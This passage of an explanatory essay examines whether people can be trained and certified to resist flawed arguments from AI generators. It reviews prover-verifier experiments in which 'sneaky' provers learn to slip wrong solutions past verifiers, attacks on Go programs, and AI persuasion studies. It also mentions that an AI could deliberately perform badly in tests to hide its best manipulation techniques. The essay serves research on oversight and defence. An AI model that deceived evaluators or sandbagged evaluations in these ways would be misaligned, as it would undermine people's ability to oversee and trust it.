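The example with three checks also shows what might happen over more rounds. Suppose the evaluators always switch to whichever check would have caught the last trick. The generator then switches to another trick and can soon return to its first one, so the evaluators are no harder to fool than before, even though both sides keep changing.

If the evaluators instead learn all three checks and have time to use them, the old tricks stop working, and the generator needs a flaw that none of the checks would find. If such flaws are rare, it will have to write more and more candidates to find each one, until the search takes more effort than the deception is worth. If they are common, it will keep finding new ones after about as many candidates as before, however many flaws the course has already covered.

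To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher needs two measurements after each round. One is the cost of a successful attack, for instance how many candidates the generator must write per argument before half of the latest graduates accept its flawed arguments. The other is how often those graduates still fall for tricks from earlier rounds. She should put the old tricks into newly written arguments. The results might look like these invented figures:

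| Outcome | Latest graduates fooled by round 1 tricks | Candidates needed in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks grow costlier | 20% | 10, 50, 300, 2,000 |
| Old tricks return | 50% | 10, 12, 9, 11 |
| New tricks keep coming | 20% | 10, 12, 9, 11 |

The cost of attack is the same in the last two rows, so a researcher who measured only cost couldn't tell whether the course should repeat more of the old material or add new material. Reviewers should also record which flaw each successful argument used.

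The generator has to start afresh in every round, with the same underlying model and method. If someone swaps in a better model for round 4, attacks may take less effort even though the graduates have improved. A second generator that took no part in earlier rounds is also useful, because the first may now produce only a narrow set of tricks that graduates know well.

Even a steep rise in cost may not deter an attacker, because one argument can fool many people. If finding an argument that works on half of all graduates costs $5,000, and the attacker shows it to a million people, the search costs half a cent per person. Computing may also get cheaper. If the computation needed for an attack doubled with each yearly revision of the course while the price of computing halved each year, the attacker would pay the same every time.

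### Five rounds between AI models

Kirchner and colleagues tested repeated training and attack in 2024, using models from the GPT-4 family that are far weaker than current ones. The problems were school mathematics, so a program could check every final answer.

Each round began with a fresh copy of the verifier, a model much smaller than the prover. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones using examples from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a prover against it, randomly telling the prover to be "helpful" or "sneaky" and rewarding it for convincing the verifier with right solutions when helpful and wrong ones when sneaky.

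In the version that worked best, the sneaky prover earned a reward only for wrong solutions that the verifier scored above the average for a batch of attempts. The reward was the difference between the solution's score and that average. If an above-average solution was right, the prover lost that difference instead. It lost a point for any solution that did not beat the average.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes examples of how the errors could change. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then miscalculates 5 times 9 as 36. One from round 3 makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so that she is 15 and her father is 75. Its arithmetic is all correct, so a reader who checked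 only the arithmetic would accept it.

OpenAI explains that a trick stopped working in the next round because the verifier had already seen examples of it, so the prover had to look for another. To test whether the verifiers had become harder to fool in general, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, using three different rewards. These attackers generally needed more training steps to succeed against later verifiers. Within the steps allowed, no attack beat a verifier about a hundredth of the prover's size after the initial round. A verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size was easier to exploit, and two of the three attacks kept beating it until round 4.

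This looks like the outcome in which attacks take more effort, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. Human evaluators may benefit from being very different from a language model, but a generator with a good proxy for graduates of a course would have much the same advantage as a prover that can simulate its verifier.

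The prover's reward also mattered. In another version, the prover received the verifier's score, except when a solution didn't fit its role, which earned a fixed penalty. Under this reward, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 before rising later. This was probably because the helpful and sneaky solutions had come to differ in style, so that even a very small model could tell them apart. The verifier could then score well in training by recognising the style, without learning much about mathematics. A course could go wrong in the same way if its flawed and sound arguments came from different writers.

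*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a follow-up study, adds little evidence about what happens over many rounds of training and attack. The original method made the prover's solutions easier to check but less often correct. To fix this, Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another, the faithful translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier could check them. A sneaky translator received the right answer and had to argue for a wrong one. The faithful translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy (56.9% against 57.0%), whereas a model trained in roughly the original way reached 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in round 2 than in round 1, but Kim and Lee show only those two rounds, used small models and did not test people.

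### Nine rounds of Go

Experiments with programs that play the board game Go are less encouraging. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacks on KataGo, a very strong Go program, by an adversary trained to exploit its weaknesses. KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games from positions in which such an attack was under way. KataGo gradually became immune to that adversary, but the adversary overcame this defence after further training. The new attack needed more computing for each gain in its win rate, so the researchers thought that much more of this defensive training might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

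*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes nine rounds of attack and retraining. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so later training had not undone its resistance to them. It still lost to the latest attacker, which was trained with only 26% as much computing as the defender, and it was vulnerable to another attacker trained outside the nine rounds. This is close to the outcome in which attackers keep finding new tricks. The defender resisted somewhat better when it could search more possible moves before playing, so giving human evaluators more time might also help a little.

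A Go program has to play well for an entire game and can lose because of one exploitable habit, whereas an evaluator only has to notice that one step in an argument fails, and she can say that she isn't sure. Still, the researchers would have concluded that the final defender was robust if they had tested it only against the earlier attackers.

### What people caught

Kirchner and colleagues also showed solutions to people, and the results differed between the two kinds of prover. In the main experiment, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. The contractors received no training in checking mathematics and no feedback on whether their verdicts were right, so the improvement came from changes in the prover's solutions.

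Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people had one minute per solution and saw all the solutions from one round before moving on to the next, over the course of a month. By the later rounds they may have been tired or bored, which could have lowered their accuracy even if the solutions were no more deceptive. Or they may have improved with practice, in which case the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

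Some separate evidence suggests that the solutions did become more deceptive. GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, and in later rounds it rated the average portion as more valid but the worst portion of each solution as about equally bad. So the errors were probably concentrated in fewer places, where a hurried reader could more easily miss them.

The pilot shows what may happen to people who get no training while a generator improves against an AI verifier. The verifier learned from earlier attacks, but the ten people did not. If they had been taught each round's tricks before seeing the next round, their accuracy might have held steady or risen, so the result is weak evidence against training people. It is also a reason not to assume that people are safe because an AI verifier has become harder to fool.

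### Why people are harder to retrain

The verifier in these experiments kept its ability to detect earlier tricks because each new copy was trained on examples from every previous round. People learn in sequence, so if this year's lessons cover missing facts, last year's skill at spotting equivocation may fade, as the gains from phishing and misinformation training often do. The generator could then succeed with equivocation again, even though it is still on the syllabus.

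It is hard to decide how much time a course with many rounds should give to old flaws. When Kim and Lee trained their verifiers, they gave each round twice the weight of the one before. After round 2, 57% of the examples came from round 2, 29% from round 1 and 14% from round 0. By round 10, the same rule would leave round 0 with about one example in 2,000, and a student might never practise on it. Giving each round an equal share would avoid this, but each new flaw would still reduce the practice on the others unless the course became longer.

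Retraining also takes far longer. A two-hour refresher for 10,000 graduates uses 20,000 hours of their time, and some of them won't attend. The generator can use a new trick on all of them as soon as it finds one.

Fatigue limits what people can do with the checks they have learned. Zhang and colleagues include it in their model, along with effort, expertise and how demanding each check is. Several small checks can be more reliable than one large one if they are much easier to carry out, but each extra check leaves less effort for the others and creates another chance to reject a sound argument by mistake. Suppose that, whatever happened in earlier checks, a flawed argument has at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and a sound argument has a 95% chance because people sometimes make mistakes. After five checks, at most about 3% of flawed arguments and about 77% of sound ones will have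 passed them all. After ten, those figures fall to 0.1% and 60%. These numbers are illustrative, and Zhang and colleagues have no human data. They cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some flawed arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Repeated attacks could also make people distrust good arguments. Someone who has learned every year that another kind of convincing argument was a trick may reasonably start to suspect anything convincing. Suppose the graduates' discrimination stays at a d′ of 1.5 throughout, but each round of training makes them more inclined to reject:

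| | Response bias (c) | Flawed arguments accepted | Sound arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.0 | 23% | 77% |
| After round 2 | 0.5 | 11% | 60% |
| After round 3 | 1.0 | 4% | 40% |

Getting a flawed argument accepted would become harder and harder for the generator, and a researcher who measured only that difficulty would report growing resistance, even though the graduates now reject most of the sound arguments too. She should therefore measure how hard it is for the generator to reduce d′, the graduates' ability to tell sound arguments from flawed ones, to a given level.

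Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by training their verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. The verifier had to score the right solution higher, so giving low scores in general did not help. A course could likewise give students two arguments for the same conclusion and ask which is sound. But people outside the course usually meet one argument at a time, so students would also need practice judging single arguments.

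### Practising against an AI that had won

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when skilled people practise against a stronger AI. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people by text. Most conversations were about UK policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader.

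The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the main comparison, the AI systems still moved opinions about 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

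But when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, the coached debaters tied with it. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

The experiment coached debaters to persuade but didn't train the people they were talking to, so it can't show whether practice against an AI helps people resist it. A debater who understands why the AI wins may still type too slowly to copy it, but an evaluator only has to notice that the generator's argument fails, not write a better one. Eight hours of coaching is also much less than a university course. The failure of coaching is therefore a poor reason to give up on training evaluators.

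The effect of slowing the AI down is more relevant. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, so a participant who checked all 37 claims would have about 23 seconds for each and no time to write a reply. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to change minds more. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Whether a persuader had made many false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

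### Restricting the generator

If much of an AI system's advantage comes from how much it can say, limiting its output might protect people more than another round of lessons. A company could cap the length of its chatbot's arguments or make the chatbot wait while the user checks a claim. These limits would apply to everyone, and nobody would have to remember them. A related approach, suggested by Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover, is to train the system to write in a way that people can check.

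Under the limit in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI still changed opinions about as much as the coached debaters did, which was nearly ten points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject. The limit made the AI's messages both shorter and slower, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

Short arguments can also be misleading. The argument that Mara does nothing wrong because she has a right to refuse is 33 words long, well under the average of about 50 words that the researchers set for the AI. A length limit would help most against arguments that hide a bad step in a long discussion or make claims faster than anyone can check them.

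Limits also make the AI less useful to honest users. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they learned from it were each about 12 points out of 100 lower when the AI was slowed. Some of what the slowed AI left out may have been true and useful. A limit on moral arguments could likewise remove a qualification or an answer to an obvious objection.

Enforcement is a harder problem. A company can restrict its own chatbot, but someone running their own model can ignore a length limit, or divide a long argument among several accounts. Training would still matter when the people who control the generator are trying to deceive. A researcher could compare the two remedies by giving trained and untrained people arguments from a limited and an unlimited generator, and measuring d′ in all four groups. If training helped only when the generator was limited, training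 and a length limit would work best together.

### Finding the tricks first

A 2022 essay, *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?*, proposes deliberately running repeated rounds of attack and defense before real attackers do. In a secure setting, researchers would train an AI system to persuade people of statements already known to be true or false. Another system would study the conversations and describe any manipulation in terms people can understand. Researchers would then teach people and simple AI detectors to recognize these techniques, and the detectors would warn a reader when one appeared. The persuader would try again against people who had the detectors, and the process would repeat until the persuader found no new techniques.

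One technique the essay gives as an example is using the word "important" in two slightly different senses, so that the conclusion doesn't follow. A course on moral arguments covers this kind of flaw, and people can confirm it once somebody has pointed it out. The essay also suggests estimating how much more often a technique appears in arguments for false statements than in arguments for true ones. A detector could then give a reader a specific reason for doubt, such as that deceptive systems use a certain structure three times as often as truthful ones, which would be more useful than a general warning.

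The essay predicts that repeated rounds of training and attack would favour the truth. Some techniques persuade people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, while others, such as valid deduction from known facts, work much better for truths. Once detectors treat the first kind as a warning sign, a persuader defending a true statement will switch to the second kind, and one defending a false statement will try to imitate good reasoning. The result then depends on whether the imitations improve faster than the detectors do, and the essay gives no reason to expect either outcome. In Go, the attacker was still winning after nine rounds of training and attack.

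The plan would also require researchers to label the reasoning itself in moral arguments. The essay sorts arguments by whether the statement they defend is true, so detectors might learn to accept equivocations that support popular conclusions.

The essay raises several other problems. A technique might appear only in a particular setting, so tests on general knowledge would miss it. A system might deliberately perform badly during the tests to keep its best techniques secret. A detector that reads one text at a time could not notice a chatbot that influences people by rarely saying anything good about a certain group. Experiments with people are also slow. According to the essay, the method should help with somewhat more capable AI systems but not with vastly superhuman ones.

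The most serious objection is that the research could give people effective ways to manipulate one another. A technique that works without superhuman intelligence would be useful to fraudsters and political operatives as soon as it leaked. Researchers couldn't train the public to resist it without also revealing it to them. The danger depends on what the research finds. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a lesson on equivocation, which has been in textbooks for centuries, but publishing a newly discovered weakness with no known defence would be much more dangerous. Researchers could teach people to recognise a technique that exploits such a weakness while withholding the most effective examples, though a capable AI system may be able to write its own from a clear description.

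Defence may also be harder than attack. One update can often fix a software security hole for every user, but each person has to be taught about a new persuasion technique, remember the lesson, and recognise the technique in an argument that looks nothing like the example. An attacker can use the technique the day he learns it. Simple, devastating tricks may be rare, because people have long deceived one another and have had to learn to resist. That history is less reassuring about techniques that only a superhuman persuader could discover.

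Detectors would remove part of the attacker's advantage, because a company can update a detector for all its users on the same day. But a person who relies on a detector may be no harder to fool without it. An attacker who obtained a copy could also test arguments on it and keep only those that raised no warning.

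## Can a fixed test certify lasting discernment?

No fixed test can show that people will keep recognising flawed arguments from generators that don't exist yet. It can support narrower claims, so the people who issue a certificate need to decide exactly what they are claiming. Suppose a university wants to certify graduates of its course on moral argument. It could claim any of the following:

| Claim | Wording | Evidence needed |
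|---|---|---|
| Detection | The holder spots flaws like those in the test | Verdicts on a random sample of such arguments, along with sound ones |
| Bounded resistance | Graduates resist a stated class of adversary up to a stated attack budget | Adaptive tests at that budget, with new graduates as judges |
| Future resistance | Graduates will resist later adversaries too | A reason to think that their method works on any argument, whoever wrote it |

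A fixed test suits the detection claim but can't support the claim of bounded resistance, because nobody adapted its arguments to the graduates. Even an adaptive test can't fully support that claim, which covers every adversary in the class, because a researcher can try only a few of them. The certificate should therefore name the adversaries tried.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published machine-learning defences, most of which had reported near-zero failure on weaker tests. People differ from software, so this result doesn't predict how well a training course would work. But it is a good reason not to infer resistance to adaptive arguments from a high score on a fixed test.

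### Sixty items without a mistake

Suppose a graduate called Ines judges 60 flawed arguments, which the university drew at random from a large pool, and rejects them all. If her true fooling rate is p and her mistakes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

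The university can therefore say with 95% confidence that Ines's fooling rate is below about 5%, for arguments drawn as the test items were. (Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same answer.)

Now suppose that her true rate is 5% and an adversary makes 60 independent attempts with arguments from the same pool. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

These two results are consistent because they come from the same calculation. If Ines accepted 5% of flawed arguments, she would reject 60 in a row only about one time in 20. The university therefore treats her perfect score as evidence that her rate is probably lower than 5%. At a 5% rate, an adversary who made 60 attempts would succeed at least once about 19 times in 20.

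The 5% is an upper bound, and Ines's true error rate could be much lower. If it is 1%, the adversary's chance falls to 45%, and if it is 0.1%, to about 6%. But a perfect score on 60 items does little to show which rate is right. To show with 95% confidence that an adversary with 60 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, she would have to judge about 3,500 flawed arguments without a mistake.

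Her 60 items may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If they consist of 12 tricks in five wordings each, and anyone who sees through a trick in one wording sees through it in all five, she has in effect passed only 12 items, and the upper bound rises to about 22%. She could also have passed by rejecting every argument, so the university has to report how many sound arguments she accepted.

If 10,000 people with a fooling rate of 10% took the test, about 18 of them would get a perfect score by luck. The university would wrongly certify all 18 as having a rate below 5%. So "95% confidence" does not mean that 95% of certificates are correct.

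### One success or the average

The average matters most when mistakes are small and people can correct them. If Ines advises friends on everyday disagreements, being fooled 5% of the time may be acceptable. But if one bad argument could persuade her to give away her savings or hand over confidential records, judging the next 59 arguments correctly wouldn't repair the damage.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the same distinction for AI systems that learn by acting. Most theories of learning add up the results of each action, so a system can do well despite some serious mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each day has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days.

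The average can also mislead if the adversary doesn't choose arguments at random. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an adversary who finds a single mistake in a classifier can repeat it. Likewise, an adversary that finds one argument that fools Ines could send it to her again, or to other graduates who might share her weakness. People could then accept far more than 5% of the arguments it sends, even though every argument came from the same pool as the test.

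### Why a fixed test can't cover later generators

Suppose a test draws its items from a pool of arguments that contains no misleading analogies. Ines and another graduate, Jonas, respond identically to every argument in the pool, but Ines would reject misleading analogies and Jonas would accept every one. They would get the same score on 60 items or 60 million, so no score can show whether a graduate is like Ines or like Jonas. A later generator that wrote only misleading analogies would fool Jonas every time.

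The university could add analogies to the pool, but a finite test always leaves out some arguments, and the adversary can choose its arguments after the test is over. A larger sample would give a better estimate of the fooling rate for the test's own generator, but no information about arguments that this generator would never write.

A simple inequality shows what the score does imply about another generator:

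F(new) ≤ F(test) + D

F is the fooling rate with each generator's arguments. D is the total variation distance between the generators, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of arguments. Goldwasser and colleagues use the same inequality for how often a classifier refuses to answer, and it also holds for the fooling rate if the evaluator hasn't changed. If the rate on the test is 5% and D is 0.1, the rate with the new generator is at most 15%. If the two generators never write the same argument, D is 1 and the inequality puts no limit on the new rate.

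This bound is often too pessimistic. Two AI systems with very different styles would have a distance close to 1 even if they used the same flaws, and a change of style might not affect Ines. But the university would need evidence about which differences matter to people, and it can't measure the distance to a generator that nobody has built.

This reasoning still allows some things to be certified, such as bridges. Engineers combine load tests with the physics of steel and concrete to predict how a bridge will respond to untested loads, and ordinary traffic isn't chosen to exploit the bridge's weakest point. To certify future resistance, the university would need a similar reason to expect good judgement on arguments outside the test.

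### Procedures that work on every input

Formal proofs suggest what that reason could be. Each line of a formal proof is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a program can check the lines one at a time. If none of the rules leads from true statements to a false one, the program can't approve a proof of a false conclusion from true premises, however clever the person or AI system that wrote it. Nobody has to test a sample of adversaries to establish this. If Ines followed such a procedure, the university would only have to certify that she followed it, because the guarantee would hold against every opponent.

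Checks that rely on chance can offer similar guarantees. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) explains that computer scientists call accepting a false claim a soundness error, and that they bound its probability even when the prover chooses its strategy adversarially. For six families of tasks in that paper, the probability is below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million, under the conditions of each proof. A researcher would need to sample about 25 million items without a failure to show the same thing.

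Those guarantees assume that a program carries out the checks. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and let r be the lowest chance that she does it correctly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most:

Q = 1 − r(1 − q)

She starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/Q after each passed check. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once her score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take. Zhang and colleagues prove that her chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the AI system does.

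If each check catches a false claim half the time and she never makes a mistake, Q is 0.5. Five passed checks give a score of 32, which is above the 20 (1/0.05) required for a 5% risk. She would need many more checks if each one were weaker. For example, if the conference schedule had 100 requirements and she carried out each random check correctly 90% of the time, she would need more than 300 passed checks.

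The bound r is hard to establish because it has to hold for every claim and every reply, including accurate replies that the AI system words to make the check harder. Zhang and colleagues say that an average success rate is not evidence for such a bound, and that no one has yet tested whether people can perform the checks reliably. A fixed test of whether Ines follows the procedure therefore has the same gap as a fixed test of her judgement.

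The gap could be much smaller, though. Comparing two times on a schedule is almost the same task whoever wrote the schedule, whereas each misleading analogy misleads differently. If a procedure broke every argument down into a few simple kinds of step, a generator would have less to vary, and a fixed test could cover most of what graduates have to do. The strength of the reply to the argument against fixed tests therefore depends on how far moral arguments can be broken down this way.

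### How much moral argument can people check this way?

Some moral arguments can be turned into formal proofs. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. His reasoning is, very roughly, that I regard my purposes as good and need freedom and well-being to achieve any of them, so I must claim a right to both. The same reasoning applies to every other agent. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) writes out this argument for Isabelle, a proof-checking program that can verify the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second.

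Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first had to add premises missing from Gewirth's original argument. One is, roughly, that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, there is an obligation to bring it about where possible. They also changed the principle "ought implies can" to "ought implies ought to can", which means that someone who ought to do something also ought to be able to do it. A critic could accept every step of the proof and reject either premise. They also used Isabelle to confirm that the premises are consistent, but consistent premises can still be false. They say they are not trying to defend Gewirth's theory.

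*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) presents a computer-checked proof that lying is prohibited, but the proof has a similar limit because it relies on a particular definition of lying and an assumption about a convention of trust. The paper calls the definition uncontroversial, but a deceptive generator could put the flaw in a definition.

A program that checks formal proofs catches an equivocation only if the person who translates the argument into symbols has already noticed it. Take the argument that Mara does right to refuse her brother because she has a right to refuse. If the translator uses one symbol for having a right and another for doing right, the proof fails because nothing connects them. Repairing it would require the premise that people never act wrongly when they do what they have a right to do, which most readers will see is false. But if the translator uses the same symbol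 for both, the program will approve the argument. As Zhang and colleagues note, checking a formal version of a claim doesn't show that it matches the original.

Formal checking can therefore establish that a conclusion follows from explicit premises whose terms have fixed meanings. A person can also compare the factual premises with a list of agreed facts. But neither check can settle whether a moral premise is true, whether a reason is strong enough, or whether the argument leaves out something important. For example, Mara's promise to help Tomas move house may be a good reason for her to help, until we learn that he has hired movers. There is no complete list of the facts that could matter in this way. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees for the related reason that such judgments have no definite truth value to check.

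A university could reasonably certify that graduates can spot an invalid step once somebody has spelled out the argument. That would be useful, but much of the skill of judging moral arguments is spelling them out.

### Abstaining and asking for help

An evaluator who doesn't have to judge every argument can avoid some mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a machine-learning classifier that can refuse to classify some items will make few errors on items chosen by an adversary, while refusing few ordinary ones. Their algorithm first learns a rule from ordinary examples. The adversary, which knows the rule, can then choose any new items. The algorithm looks for other rules that fit the ordinary examples about equally well but disagree with the original rule on many of the new items, and it refuses to classify the items on which they disagree.

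Ines could do something similar. Suppose "reject arguments that repeat a moral word" and "reject arguments in which a word changes meaning" both fit all the examples in her course. The two rules give different results for the rewritten argument for Mara's refusal, which repeats no moral word but relies on two meanings of "object". If Ines isn't sure which rule is right, she should say that she doesn't know.

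The drawback of this guarantee is that nobody can cap the share of the adversary's items that the algorithm refuses. If honest writers also started to argue in unfamiliar ways, Ines might have to refuse most good arguments too. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that there is a trade-off between a classifier's ordinary performance and its robustness to attack, whatever method determines when it abstains. Ines also can't always wait to decide, since Tomas needs to know by Saturday whether she will help him move.

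The proof also makes assumptions that may not fit moral arguments. The correct answers must follow a fixed rule from a known class of limited complexity, and nobody has identified such a class for moral reasoning. The algorithm must also process many new items together before refusing any, so that it can detect an adversary that repeats one successful trick. A person who reads one argument at a time can't do this, although a website that handles thousands of arguments might.

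Instead of abstaining, Ines could ask someone more expert. Plaut and colleagues studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They found that, in general, the learner must either keep asking constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner can come to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

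This better result assumes that what the mentor advised in one case is probably safe in similar cases. The follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), adds that the learner must be able to recognise unfamiliar situations, or it will ask too often. Sophistical arguments make unfamiliar situations hard to recognise because they resemble good arguments. If a mentor had approved the argument that Mara owes Tomas a day's work, Ines might not think to ask about the argument that Mara owes him her job. The mentor can also be fooled by equivocations, and a learner that does almost as well as that mentor will accept them too.

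These results are about algorithms, so they don't show that people would abstain or ask at the right times. The university could test that by letting graduates answer "unsure" or send an argument to an expert. It would then have to report how often they did so with sound arguments as well as flawed ones.

### What fixed tests do well

A fixed test is a good way to compare graduates over time. If the university gives each year's class the same secret items, a change in scores can't be due to harder or easier items. With new items, a difference in difficulty would be a serious risk, given how widely click rates varied between phishing lures.

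Fixed tests also take less of people's time. An adaptive test can require thousands of human verdicts, while a fixed test of 60 items takes each graduate an hour or two. If graduates do no better than untrained people on fresh items, the university can improve the course before running a more demanding test.

A fixed test is most useful for showing that graduates are vulnerable. Suppose 60 graduates each judge one randomly chosen flawed argument, and 24 of them accept it. These graduates would then very probably accept more than a quarter of arguments of this kind. The researcher doesn't need to know what later generators will be able to do, because any of them could reuse the arguments that worked. Provided reviewers have confirmed that the arguments are flawed, the result holds until the university teaches its graduates something new.

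### A certificate with an expiry date

A university that wants to claim more than detection could issue a limited certificate for the course, based on an adaptive test. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Part of the certificate | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who completed the 20-hour course in spring 2027 |
| Task | Judging written arguments of up to 150 words about promises, debts and favours, with no time limit |
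| Generator | A named AI system with the full syllabus, plus two human writers |
| Attack budget | 1,000 candidates per argument and 6,000 verdicts from other graduates |
| Result for graduates | Accepted 24% of flawed and 71% of sound arguments (d′ = 1.26) |
| Result for untrained people | Accepted 41% of flawed and 73% of sound arguments (d′ = 0.84) |
| Date of test | June 2027 |
| Expiry | March 2028, or earlier if the items leak or a new generator does clearly better |

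The training gain of 0.42 applies to the group. Some graduates may have no resistance, so an employer who wants to know about Ines would need her own test results. The certificate should also give the fooling rate at smaller budgets.

A certificate needs an expiry date partly because graduates forget and partly because adversaries improve. The university could choose the date by testing a new sample of graduates against the best available argument generator every three months. Suppose it has promised to keep the share of graduates fooled below 35%, and that share starts at 24% and rises by about three percentage points with each test. It would reach about 33% after nine months and 36% after a year, so the certificate should last nine months.

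That calculation assumes adversaries will keep improving at the same pace. A much better generator could appear the week after the test, so the university should also withdraw the certificate early if a new generator fools graduates much more often. Renewal should require a new adaptive test. Later certificates could last longer if attacks require more resources with each round of training, but they might have to be very short if new tricks keep appearing.

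### Leaked items and teaching to the test

A leak can ruin a fixed test. Suppose someone would accept 30% of the flawed arguments if they were new to him. His chance of rejecting all 60 would be about one in 2 billion. But if he has seen the answers to 55, he only has to judge five himself, and his chance rises to about 17%. Leaks also help adversaries, who can see which flaws the university looks for and have their generator use others.

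Scores can also rise without a leak if teachers concentrate on what the test measures. An experiment with a language model shows how a measure of good judgement can improve while judgement doesn't. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small model generate arguments about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and the researchers trained it to write more like the winners. When the options appeared in the opposite order, the model changed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards.

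Three other results barely changed or got worse after training, so someone who measured only this kind of consistency would have concluded too easily that the model had become a better judge. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of cases against 45.3%). It accepted a user's misleading framing slightly more often, and its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also gave the original model four carefully chosen examples instead of training it. This cut the order effect to 2.1% and made the model less likely to side with the narrator, but the share of posts in which it accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 29.0%.

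The researchers rewarded the model for the quality of its arguments, not for consistency, so the training was not exactly teaching to the test. Students may respond differently from a language model. But a course could produce the same pattern if, for instance, students learned to define every key term and still accepted whatever facts the argument mentioned.

To limit both problems, the university could have a separate team write the test after the course is final, without telling the teachers which flaws it will cover. The team could also add new items each year and give the old and new items to both graduates and an untrained group. Suppose graduates reject 90% of the old flawed arguments and 70% of the new ones, while untrained people reject 60% and 58%. The new arguments are only slightly harder for untrained people, so most of the graduates' 20-point drop probably comes from leaked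 items or teaching to the test. The university should then retire the old items and stop issuing certificates based on them.
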